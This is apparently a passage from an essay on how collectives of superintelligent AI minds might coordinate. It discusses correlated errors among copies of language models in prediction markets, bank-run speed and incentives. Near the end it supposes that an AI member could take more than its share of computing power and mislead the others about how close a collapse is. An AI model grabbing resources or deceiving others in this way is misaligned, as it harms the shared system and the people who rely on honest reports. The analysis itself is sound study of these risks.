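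Superintelligent minds might have their greatest advantage over people in randomised response. Suppose again that 10,000 members see an offensive message and think 100 rebukes would be fair. They could agree on a public random number and a formula that uses it to pick exactly 100 members, instead of each tossing a private coin. Everyone could then check who had been chosen, so nobody would mistake silence for approval, and any extra rebuke would visibly break the rule. The members would need a complete list of who had seen the message and a penalty for ignoring the draw. Minds that could read each other's code might need no penalty, because they could check in advance that everyone would obey.

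### Members who err together

Most of these advantages are greater if the members are alike, since near-copies can predict and trust one another more easily. But near-copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 traders each have a 10% chance of misjudging whether a bank is sound. If their errors are independent, there is practically no chance that most of them will be wrong at once, but if they are exact copies with the same information, there is a 10% chance that all of them will be.

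In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small language model traded on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between any two copies' errors averaged 0.70. If ρ is this correlation, N copies are equivalent to an estimated N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 forecasters, and adding more can never raise that number above 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%), and markets of up to 40 copies did no better.

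More accurate members did not make the group more varied. When developers further trained a larger model to give the kinds of answers that people or other models had rated highly, its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%, but so did the correlation between its copies' errors, from 0.47 to 0.75. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Mixing two different models raised the number of effective forecasters to about 2.3. The questions were about common misconceptions, so the agents' errors may have been more alike than usual.

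Models from different companies may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But the method exaggerates the similarity because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If half the events happened, two forecasters who each picked a random number between 40% and 60% for every question would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99, even though their forecasts were unrelated. The human figure may come from a different calculation, so the gap between people and models is uncertain.

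Members of a superintelligent collective might converge on one method even if they knew the danger of doing so. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared algorithm can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its failures all come at once. A superintelligent collective could assign different methods to its members more thoroughly than any human society can, but each member would have to accept a method it might consider second best.

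### Speed and incentives

Faster minds could panic faster. In March 2023, phones and online banking helped depositors withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. Minds that thought a million times faster than people could do two months of human thinking during a five-second trading halt. That might be enough to calm a panic if they already had the facts. If they needed an audit of the bank, they would still have to wait for it, and they would have far more time to speculate than people would.

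The hardest problem may be one that intelligence does not reduce. Suppose 1,000 equally brilliant minds, none of them malicious, share a limited supply of computing power. One member can gain 10 units by taking more than its share, which raises the risk of a collapse by five percentage points. In a collapse, every member would lose one unit. The society's expected loss is 50 units, but the member's own share is only 0.05, so it gains by going ahead even though it foresees the danger perfectly. A better forecast could make matters worse by helping the member time its exit.

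The members could agree in advance to limit whoever gets ahead, since any of them might be the one who suffers. But if they limited computing power, members might just compete for data or for influence over the rules instead, and a powerful member could mislead the rest about how close a collapse was. Members who could read each other's code could partly solve this, as in program equilibrium, by refusing to deal with any program that would break the limit, though this works only while the rule-breaker still needs the others.

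Changing what members gain and lose can work better than warning them. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Other reforms also helped, and many of the weakest banks had already closed. But insurance removed the reason to run, so insured depositors no longer needed to predict what others would do. Silicon Valley Bank still had a run in 2023, when over 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit.
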